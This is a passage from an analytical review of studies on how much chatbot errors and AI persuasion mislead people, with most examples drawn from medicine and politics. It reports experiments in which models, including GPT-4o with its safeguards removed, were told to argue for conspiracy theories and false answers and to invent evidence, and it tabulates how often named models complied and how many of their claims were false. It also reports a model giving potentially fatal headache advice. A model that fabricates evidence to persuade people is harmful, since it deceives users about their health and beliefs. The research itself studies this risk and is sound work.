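The studies also differed in how much misinformation participants saw. Loomba's participants saw five pieces, while Greene and Murphy's saw each invented story once, mixed in with true ones. A single headline is also a very short message, and Schmid and Bauer's figure for short messages is close to zero. Van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition increases belief most over the first few exposures, so going from one exposure to five could raise belief noticeably. But the third experiment by de Saint Laurent and colleagues suggests that greater belief does not necessarily lower intentions.

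The measured effect also depends on what the control group reads. Loomba's control group read facts about a vaccine. If those facts made people keener to have it, they account for part of the 6-point gap, and a comparison with a neutral text would show less harm from misinformation. A control message can also hide an effect. De Saint Laurent and colleagues describe an experiment by MacFarlane and others in which 678 people read about vitamin E. Those who read that it treated COVID-19 were not willing to pay more for it than the control group, but the control group had read messages recommending vitamin E for other purposes.

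A neutral control suits a false post that someone scrolls past, because without the post they would have read about something else. A person who asks a chatbot a question would often have searched for the answer elsewhere without it, and might have found a correct one. For them, the right comparison may be closer to Loomba's, and Schmid and Bauer's 0.24 could understate b₁ − b₀. It could also overstate b₁ − b₀ if the person would have found the same false claim elsewhere.

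Participants may also guess a study's purpose and answer accordingly. After each of the five items, Loomba's participants were asked whether it made them less inclined to get vaccinated and whether they agreed with it and trusted it. De Saint Laurent and colleagues argue that these repeated questions may have contributed to the fall in intentions. To hide their own purpose better, they took participants' views on vaccines from answers already on file with Prolific, the recruitment website, and asked about vaccination alongside flying, exercise and giving to charity. Guessing can also make the effect of a falsehood look smaller, since people who spot it may want to show that it hasn't fooled them.

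Finally, experimenters make people pay attention. In one old trial in the review by Schmid, Altay and Scherer, misleading food advertisements gave children wrong ideas about how much fruit the products contained when the children were told to concentrate and saw the advertisements outside a programme. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave no such instruction and showed the advertisements during a real television programme. Experiments may therefore exaggerate the effect of posts that people barely glance at. This matters less for chatbots, because people usually read an answer they have asked for.

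### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes, and there is little evidence about what happens later. A single reading can affect belief for at least a few days. In the third experiment by de Saint Laurent and colleagues, people who had seen an anti-vaccine headline once, about three days earlier, judged it more accurate than people seeing it for the first time.

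The effect can be larger after a delay. In an experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who had not seen the false claims gave them an average belief rating of 4.29. Among people who saw the claims without a correction, those who rated them immediately gave an average of 3.88, which was not significantly different from 4.29, and those who rated them after a delay gave 5.06, which was significantly higher. A claim may seem familiar, and so more plausible, once people have forgotten where they saw it. If the researchers had tested people only immediately, they would have concluded that the claims did no harm.

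The effects of corrections seem to fade. Porter and colleagues questioned people again after two weeks in seven of their ten countries and found that 39% of the improvement from reading a fact-check remained, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effects of false claims faded at the same rate, Schmid and Bauer's estimate of 0.24 would shrink to about 0.09 after two weeks. For a claim that 30% of people believe anyway, the increase in the share who believe it would fall from 9 percentage points to about 3. This is only an illustration, since the effects of false claims may well fade more slowly or more quickly than those of corrections.

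The best time to measure a false claim's effect depends on how soon people act on it. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child will probably act within minutes, so the relevant effect is the one measured straight after reading. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated next month has time to forget a false claim, but also to come across it again.

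## What happens when a chatbot argues for something false

Unlike a headline, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. To find out how much difference this makes, researchers have instructed language models to persuade people of particular claims, including false ones, and measured how much participants' beliefs changed.

### Conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to discuss the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

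The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed and instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. The conversations typically lasted about five minutes. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. Belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but rose by that much for only 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the second experiment, GPT-4o with its normal safeguards had much the same effects (+11.9 and −12.9).

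Costello and colleagues convert the rise of 13.6 points into a standardised effect of 1.19, about five times Schmid and Bauer's average of 0.24 for fixed texts. Much of that gap probably comes from including only people who started between 25 and 75. This kept the standard deviation of the starting scores to about 11 points, and dividing the rise by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger effect. If the standard deviation had been 25, as it might be in an unscreened group, the same rise would be an effect of about 0.54, only a little larger than Schmid and Bauer's 0.41 for long messages.

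None of the four experiments had a control group that discussed something else. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change in such groups. Without one, random assignment allows a reliable estimate only of the gap between the group that heard the case for a theory and the group that heard the case against it, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment. If thinking about a theory for a few minutes raises belief in it by 3 points, then the case for it raised belief by only 10.6 points, and the case against it lowered belief by 15.1.

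Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did include a control group. Participants took a quiz of two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1%, so the share choosing the wrong answer rose from 29.8% to 44.9%. This 15-point increase is a fairly direct estimate of b₁ − b₀. Human persuaders, who also earned money for success, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. However, the rules banned web searches, so the control group answered from memory, whereas many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have searched the web.

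### Correction, and instructions to be truthful

At the end of Costello's experiments, everyone who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have lied to them. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, was 99% confident after the first conversation, and was 10% confident after the second.

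So people can give up these beliefs, at least within minutes of acquiring them. But people misled by a chatbot at home don't usually get a quick, point-by-point correction. The experiments also can't show whether beliefs held for months would be as easy to change.

The third experiment tested prevention by instructing GPT-4o to make accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against them lowered it by 11.0 points, about as much as before. The increase was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often arguing against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% of what it had been when the same model was free to lie.

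The remaining effect is a problem for anyone counting false statements, because the truthful model could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Only 5.9% of its claims for the theories were false, and the share was only 22.8% even when GPT-4o was free to lie.

The fourth experiment used four more advanced models with their normal safeguards, again with permission to invent evidence.

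| Model told to argue for the theory | Average change in belief | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, whatever its instructions, and so reduced belief in them. GPT-4o, also made by OpenAI, had complied with requests to argue for them 97% of the time. Whether a chatbot will argue for a falsehood on request therefore depends on its developer's choices and can change from one model to the next.

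Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. Among people who heard the case against their theory, the share who would probably post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2. The case for the theories had much less effect. The share who would probably post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither rise was quite statistically significant, and didn't detectably change with Gemini. These models had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points, so people seem more cautious about repeating a new belief in public than about holding it, although the experiment didn't test real posts.

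### Why conversations persuade

The largest study of persuasion by chatbots is about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group. Most political opinions are neither true nor false, so the results are evidence about how chatbots persuade rather than how often people come to believe something false.

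Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.6 points more. Conversations were therefore about one and a half times as persuasive as messages. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

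This comparison doesn't separate the effect of being able to reply from the effect of the amount of text. Conversations averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes, so people probably read far more than 200 words. A later study suggests that the amount matters a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In the first round, the debaters took 95 seconds to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The models later won by 4.1 points against debaters who had practised against them. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared.

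The political study had a similar result. Its models used eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. This strategy moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

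A model with web search rated 81% of these claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the combinations of model, training and instructions that they expected to be most persuasive. These averaged 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate. Conversations in general averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

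### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The inaccurate claims could be a cause of the extra persuasion or just a by-product of making so many claims. In one of two tests of this, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive (it scored 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance). But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

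Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all the versions of the experiment with each other. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, versions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. With the total held fixed, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim, so replacing a true claim with a false one made no detectable difference. This suggests that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, not that they have no effect.

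Costello's results suggest that lying does help a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories. When GPT-4o had to be truthful, it made almost as many substantive claims per conversation (12.0 instead of 12.6), but its case for the theories was much weaker. A likely explanation is that most political positions have true arguments in their favour, while a false conspiracy theory has little true evidence behind it. A mistaken answer about a medicine is more like a conspiracy theory in this respect. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 told far fewer lies than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro and was at least as persuasive, so a model can be persuasive without making up most of its case.

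### Advisers with a bad record

People who use the same chatbot repeatedly might learn to distrust it if it is often wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in most of the experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or never right. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

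Some people would switch anyway, because they were only guessing. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the results with a chance baseline:

probability of switching by chance = (1 − c) / 2

Here c is the participant's confidence in their original answer, from 0 to 1. The formula implies that someone who is certain would never switch by chance and that someone with no idea would switch half the time. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence was 21% on the fifth question, which was one they had felt least sure about, so the baseline is (1 − 0.21) / 2, or about 40%. The formula is an assumption about what people mean by their confidence ratings, since no group reconsidered the questions without an adviser.

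Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment, but not in the second. The third experiment randomly assigned people to receive this feedback or not, and made the adviser's task much harder. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on that question.

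| Fifth question | Chance baseline | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | about 40% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | about 40% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | about 3% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | about 3% | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, though 61% of unsure participants still took the word of one that had just been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. Almost half of the people who had been sure of a correct answer gave it up for an adviser that had not yet been right once. (The gap between 48% and 38% is within chance.)

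Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A voter who goes to the wrong polling station finds out the same day, but someone who takes a useless supplement for a year may never learn that it doesn't work. Jones and colleagues also found that people's trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

People may sometimes become warier without being told the answers. In Jones's second and third experiments, participants without feedback resisted false claims more than true ones on the early questions, but this didn't make them more sceptical of the adviser at the end. But in Liu and colleagues' quiz, people who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with Claude less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The results may differ because Liu's participants had money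 at stake and Jones's students didn't.

### Static hints and human advisers

In Jones's third experiment, some participants read a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The hint gave the correct answer according to an AI assistant, without any reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of these participants followed the hint, while 42% of those who had a conversation adopted the adviser's answer. This gap can't be used to convert the effects of static messages into those of chatbots, because the hint contained much less than the articles and posts in most misinformation experiments. Hackenburg's ratio of about 1.5 to 1 is a better guide because both sides of that comparison contained arguments.

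In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 advised some people and another participant advised the rest. Across all five questions, people ended up with the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was human. These figures include questions on which adviser and participant agreed from the start. On the fifth question, where they always disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded people 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded people 51% and 45% of the time, so a good record helped them very little.

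The human advisers were ordinary people recruited online. They often had to defend an answer they had rejected themselves, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. These advisers are a poor substitute for a pharmacist or a doctor, so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot over an expert.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

The experiments give limited support to the idea that true claims are much more persuasive than false ones, which would partly protect people from chatbots' errors. In Liu's quiz, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The larger drop doesn't show that falsehoods were more persuasive, because 70.2% of answers were right to begin with, leaving more room for accuracy to fall than to rise. Arguments for the truth reduced the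 number of wrong answers by 41%, while arguments for falsehoods reduced the number of right answers by only 22%.

Jones and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the truth depends on how sure people are. When they pooled their experiments, true and false answers were about equally persuasive to people who had been 50% confident in their own answer. Among people who had been 90% confident, the model succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the truth. Nearly all of this difference came from confident people who were right, because they were hard to persuade. The advantage appeared in conversations but not with hints, which people followed about equally often whether they were true or false.

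People mostly ask chatbots about things they aren't sure of, and on such questions the truth had no advantage. Confidence doesn't protect people much when it is misplaced, and 45% of the answers that Jones's participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Written explanations can mislead people too. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), deceptive explanations from a model made people's judgements of news headlines 14 percentage points less accurate.

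### What this means for accidental errors

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and most had permission to lie, so they built a whole case for the false answer and kept defending it. Even then, they conceded in 8% of the conversations in which Jones's team had told them to defend a falsehood. A chatbot without such instructions usually isn't trying to win an argument when it makes a mistake, so it would presumably back down more often when a user objected. Many accidental errors also affect only a detail. When GPT-5 was arguing for true answers, it still made a false statement in 4.8% of conversations, typically one wrong figure in an otherwise correct argument.

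The participants were also easier to persuade than most people. Costello and colleagues kept only undecided participants, and two of Jones's experiments ended with the question each person was least sure about. Undecided people are a reasonable model of someone asking about an unfamiliar drug, but not of someone who already knows the answer and mentions the subject in passing. The researchers also asked for people's full attention and measured belief straight away. Jones's participants lost nothing by being wrong and weren't allowed to look anything up, while a person about to take a tablet has good reason to check the packet.

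For these reasons, the results are closer to an upper bound on b₁ − b₀ than to a typical value for accidental errors. The difference was 15 percentage points in Liu's quiz, compared with about 9 in Schmid and Bauer's average for fixed texts if 30% of people would believe the claim anyway. Jones's experiments gave much higher figures, around 50 points for unsure people without feedback.

The true figure could be higher, because modern chatbots are right most of the time and so most resemble the adviser with a perfect record. In Jones's first experiment, 24 people heard that adviser argue for a wrong answer on the fifth question, after it had been right four times, and 23 of them believed it. The sample was small, and these people had been unsure to begin with. But the result suggests that as chatbots become more accurate, users may be more likely to believe the remaining errors, so harm could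 fall more slowly than the error rate.

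## What happens when a chatbot is wrong by mistake

Most false statements by chatbots are presumably accidents. The user has asked for help, nobody has told the model to mislead them, and the wrong answer comes in the same helpful tone as the right ones. The harm depends on whether the user notices the mistake and on what they would have found elsewhere.

### Telling good answers from bad

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can spot a bad medical answer. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Based on assessments by four doctors, they classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then ran three experiments, each with about 100 people, using 30 high-accuracy answers, 30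 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors.

In the second experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They imagined being the patient and rated each answer, mostly on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average rating | HealthTap doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid (yes or no) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
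| Answer is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

People called the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time and were about as willing to follow them as the other answers (the differences in willingness could be due to chance). One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the treatment is a drainage tube, while GPT-3 said that surgery might help. A reader who knows nothing about lungs can't tell which answer is right, so it is easy to see why people accepted the low-accuracy answers.

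Shekar and colleagues conclude that people are inclined to follow "potentially harmful medical advice", but their "low accuracy" category was broad. It included answers for which one doctor said "yes", the answer was accurate, and the other three said "maybe", even though nobody had called the answer wrong. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them stricter. Six other doctors, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and those from HealthTap. The experiment shows that people accept answers that doctors have doubts about, but some of those answers may have been harmless.

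*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reported a similar result with newer models. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and rated ChatGPT's the most accurate and least likely to cause harm. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that better models haven't made it easier for patients to judge the answers.

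### A chatty manner and a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received a reply containing misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational the assistant was and whether it offered a way to check the answer.

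People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that a chatty style makes people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine, and so less likely to apply their usual doubts about machines' judgement.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a comparison of four conditions: no checking feature, an icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button that people had to click before going on, and a button that they could ignore. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. The people who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, so we can't attribute all of their lower trust to the button. The result for the icon is discouraging because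 the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes works in much the same way.

If half of users check an answer and checking always exposes the error, then *a*, the added probability that a user acts on a false statement, falls by half. But looking for a second source takes much more effort than one click. In Yun and Bickmore's 2025 survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, only 12 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information said they cross-checked it. At that rate, checking would reduce *a* by about a fifth. The harm might fall further if people take more care over the most dangerous advice.

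### When the model knows the answer and the user doesn't get it

In both of those experiments, participants judged a single reply to a question that someone else had written. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford let people hold their own conversations. They gave 1,298 people in Britain one of ten medical scenarios, with details of symptoms and medical history, and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. Most of the control group used a search engine.

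| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Neither figure for people using models was better than the control group's. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines named a relevant condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users.

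About half of the mistakes in a study of chatbots' health advice seemed to arise because people left out important information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. One participant told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion when the scenario described gallstones. In other cases, the models gave wrong or misleading information.

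Sometimes the model was right and the person didn't use the answer. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which discusses the trial, notes that the correct condition often came up during the conversation but was missing from the final decision. If a chatbot lists gallstones, indigestion and a stomach ulcer, and one of them is correct, the user still has to pick it out.

Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain called a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. The other called it "a terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. The small difference in wording was relevant,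 since GPT-4o's reply to the first participant cited the sudden onset as a reason for concern. The second participant presumably didn't know that the sudden onset mattered.

The trial's best-known result is the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% in naming a relevant condition. Harm depends more on the actions people chose, shown in the second column, than on whether they could name their illness. With perfect communication, the share of people who named no relevant condition would have fallen from about 65% to 5%, but the share who chose the wrong action would have fallen only from about 56% to 44%, because the models themselves often got the action wrong. Poor communication therefore explains most of the failures to name a condition but a much smaller part of the wrong choices of action. Some of those choices may also have been too cautious, which usually wastes time and money rather than harming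 health.

### Harm without a false statement

The formula H = N × s × a × h counts only conversations that contain a consequential false statement. GPT-4o's reply about the headache may not qualify, because it said only that the person "might" have a migraine. A conversation in which the user overlooks a correct diagnosis certainly doesn't. To include such cases, the formula needs a second term:

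total harm = N × [s × a × h + (1 − s) × a′ × h′]

Here a′ is the added probability of a harmful action after a conversation with no consequential false statement, and h′ is the harm from that action. Misunderstandings and omissions raise a′, while good advice lowers it. If the advice prevents more harmful actions than the misunderstandings and omissions cause, a′ is negative. The whole expression is then the net effect on harm, which can be negative even though the first term is positive.

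Accuracy tests estimate s but not a′. A trial that compares chatbot users with a control group captures both, because it records what people decided, whatever the reason. The control group also shows what users would probably have decided without the chatbot. In Bean and colleagues' trial, chatbot users often chose the wrong action, but they did about as badly as people without a chatbot. The trial is evidence that those models gave little benefit over search, rather than that they did much harm.

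### Newer models

The models in that trial date from 2024, and OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask follow-up questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. The closest test had no human participants. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", and reveal the danger later. In July 2026, they put each case once to the models then behind OpenAI's chat-latest service, to Gemini 3.5 Flash and to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

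In 8 of the 12 conversations, the first reply included at least three questions that could show how urgent the problem was, which fits OpenAI's claim. But in 9 of the 12, the first reply also included self-care advice, before the patient had answered anything. The vomiting patient has diabetes and has skipped insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or medication. The patient might have closed the chat after reading the advice about toast and bananas.

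The models did better once they had more information. When a patient described a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep and waiting it out, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. They also asked questions immediately about chest pain, which sounds alarming from the start. A short instruction to ask first and advise later removed the early self-care advice in all 12 conversations, though only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues chose cases likely to produce this mistake, so 9 in 12 is not an estimate of how often chatbots make it.

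Choosing the right level of urgency also remains hard for newer systems. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Ramaswamy and others tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a Google study with real users. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults and compared a basic chatbot with two designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated all three similarly high for safety, and people who used the specialised versions were more likely to say they felt prepared. These results help in choosing between chatbots, but the study had no search group, so it can't show whether any of them is better than a web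 search.

### Chatbots compared with web search

The largest comparison of chatbots with search is about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials run for the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. In the main trial, 1,147 people did this research with either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model).

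Doing research increased participants' belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones, by about the same amount in both groups. Chatbot users took slightly less time, about 18 minutes compared with 20. The other 1,711 participants used GPT-4o, either in its normal form or with instructions to be persuasive or to agree with the user. Those instructions made no detectable difference, perhaps because participants were looking into a subject for themselves rather than defending a belief against a model instructed to argue against it.

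The evidence that chatbots and search are equally good is less precise than the paper's title suggests. On the scale of the statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. Chatbots widened it by 0.02 more than search did, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots' benefit could therefore have been smaller than search's by about a third of the average gain, or larger by half of it. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They cite their interval as support for there being no difference because it contains this whole range, but to establish that, the interval would have to fit inside the range.

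Other trials had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help in two experiments, one about crime rates and one about vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as Google users. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, Simmich (2025) asked 97 people in Queensland to navigate the Australian health system with either the free version of Microsoft Copilot or Google. Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google.

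These results don't conflict with the error rates that auditors report. A chatbot can make mistakes and still leave people better informed if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people know the answer to a question. All 100 consult a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and 80% of them accept its answer, right or wrong, while the rest keep their original view. Of the 60 people who didn't know, about 43 (60 × 0.9 × 0.8) learn the right answer. Of the 40 who did, about 3 (40 × 0.1 × 0.8) switch to a wrong one. The number who are right doubles to 80.

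The chatbots in the political trials also had an easy task. Models are trained on a great deal of text about climate change and COVID-19, and audits have found that they usually reject well-known falsehoods. A voter's question about a recently changed registration deadline would be harder. The search engines in Luettgau and colleagues' trial also had no AI-generated summaries, which many search engines now have.

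The benefit may also disappear when people stop using the tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. They improved by 21% while discussing the items with an AI system, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Relying on the AI may have weakened their judgement, though they may also have grown bored with the task.

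### How an average can hide a harmed minority

In the worked example, the average improved, but 3 people lost a correct belief. About 5 others went from not knowing to believing something false, which can leave them worse off if they would otherwise have asked a pharmacist.

Comparing chatbots with search makes it even harder to see who is harmed. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people end up right with a chatbot and 80 would have been right with a search engine. The average effect of switching to the chatbot is zero, but the 20 who are wrong need not be the same people in both cases. Anywhere from 0 to 20 people could be wrong because they used the chatbot, with an equal number right because they used it. Averages alone can't narrow this range, because each person can research a question for the first time with only one of the two tools.

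Copilot and Google users had similar average scores in Simmich's study, but their results differed on some questions. Of the Copilot users, 84% named the right service for applying for aged care, compared with 58% of Google users. But only 64% of Copilot users gave a correct telephone helpline number, compared with 79% of Google users, and only 53% fully identified a nearby mental health centre, compared with 69%. The study was small enough that either of the last two gaps could be due to chance. The scoring also didn't deduct marks for wrong information, so a user who listed one real clinic and one that didn't exist lost nothing for the second.

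*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found a much larger gap on a task for which a language model's answers were often wrong. People using a search tool built on the model made the right decision 47% of the time, while people using ordinary search did so 93% of the time. Of the 51 people using the model, 30 asked only one question on that task, and 23 of those 30 got it wrong. On four routine tasks, people using the model were right 95.3% of the time and people using ordinary search were right 92.3% of the time.

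Wrong decisions on the fifth task were 46 percentage points more common with the chatbot than with search, so accidental errors can mislead people about as much as some advisers told to argue for falsehoods. These users had little reason to be suspicious after four tasks that had gone well, and they probably had no prior opinion about the answer.

Whether the tool helps on average depends on how common such questions are. If f is the share of questions like the fifth, the gain on routine questions equals the loss on the others when

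3 × (1 − f) = 46 × f

which gives f ≈ 6%. If fewer than about 6% of questions were like the fifth, people using the model would make better decisions on average than people using ordinary search, and those who met one of the bad questions would still do far worse. The 3-point gain on routine tasks could be due to chance, so the true break-even point may be lower, or there may be none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions with a model's help, without being warned that some of its answers were wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but despite their expertise, they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

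Tests of knowledge also miss false beliefs about anything they don't cover. Luettgau and colleagues asked about 16 statements they had chosen beforehand. If a chatbot had invented a statistic about immigration that wasn't among them, a participant could have believed it without affecting the results. The study also gave all 16 statements equal weight, whereas in medicine a single mistake can outweigh many small improvements.

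Trials of this size can't detect rare injuries either. If a chatbot's mistake seriously harmed 1 user in 1,000, a trial the size of Bean and colleagues' would include, on average, about one such person, even if every participant used a chatbot. The same rate would mean 230,000 people seriously harmed among the 230 million who OpenAI says ask ChatGPT about health each week.

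## Whether changed beliefs lead to action

The formula for *a* multiplies the rise in belief by q₁ − q₀, the difference between a believer's chance of acting and a non-believer's. Experiments on false claims rarely measure this difference, because observing what people do is harder than asking what they think. Research on health habits, political campaigning and personal advice gives some idea of its size.

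### The gap between intention and behaviour

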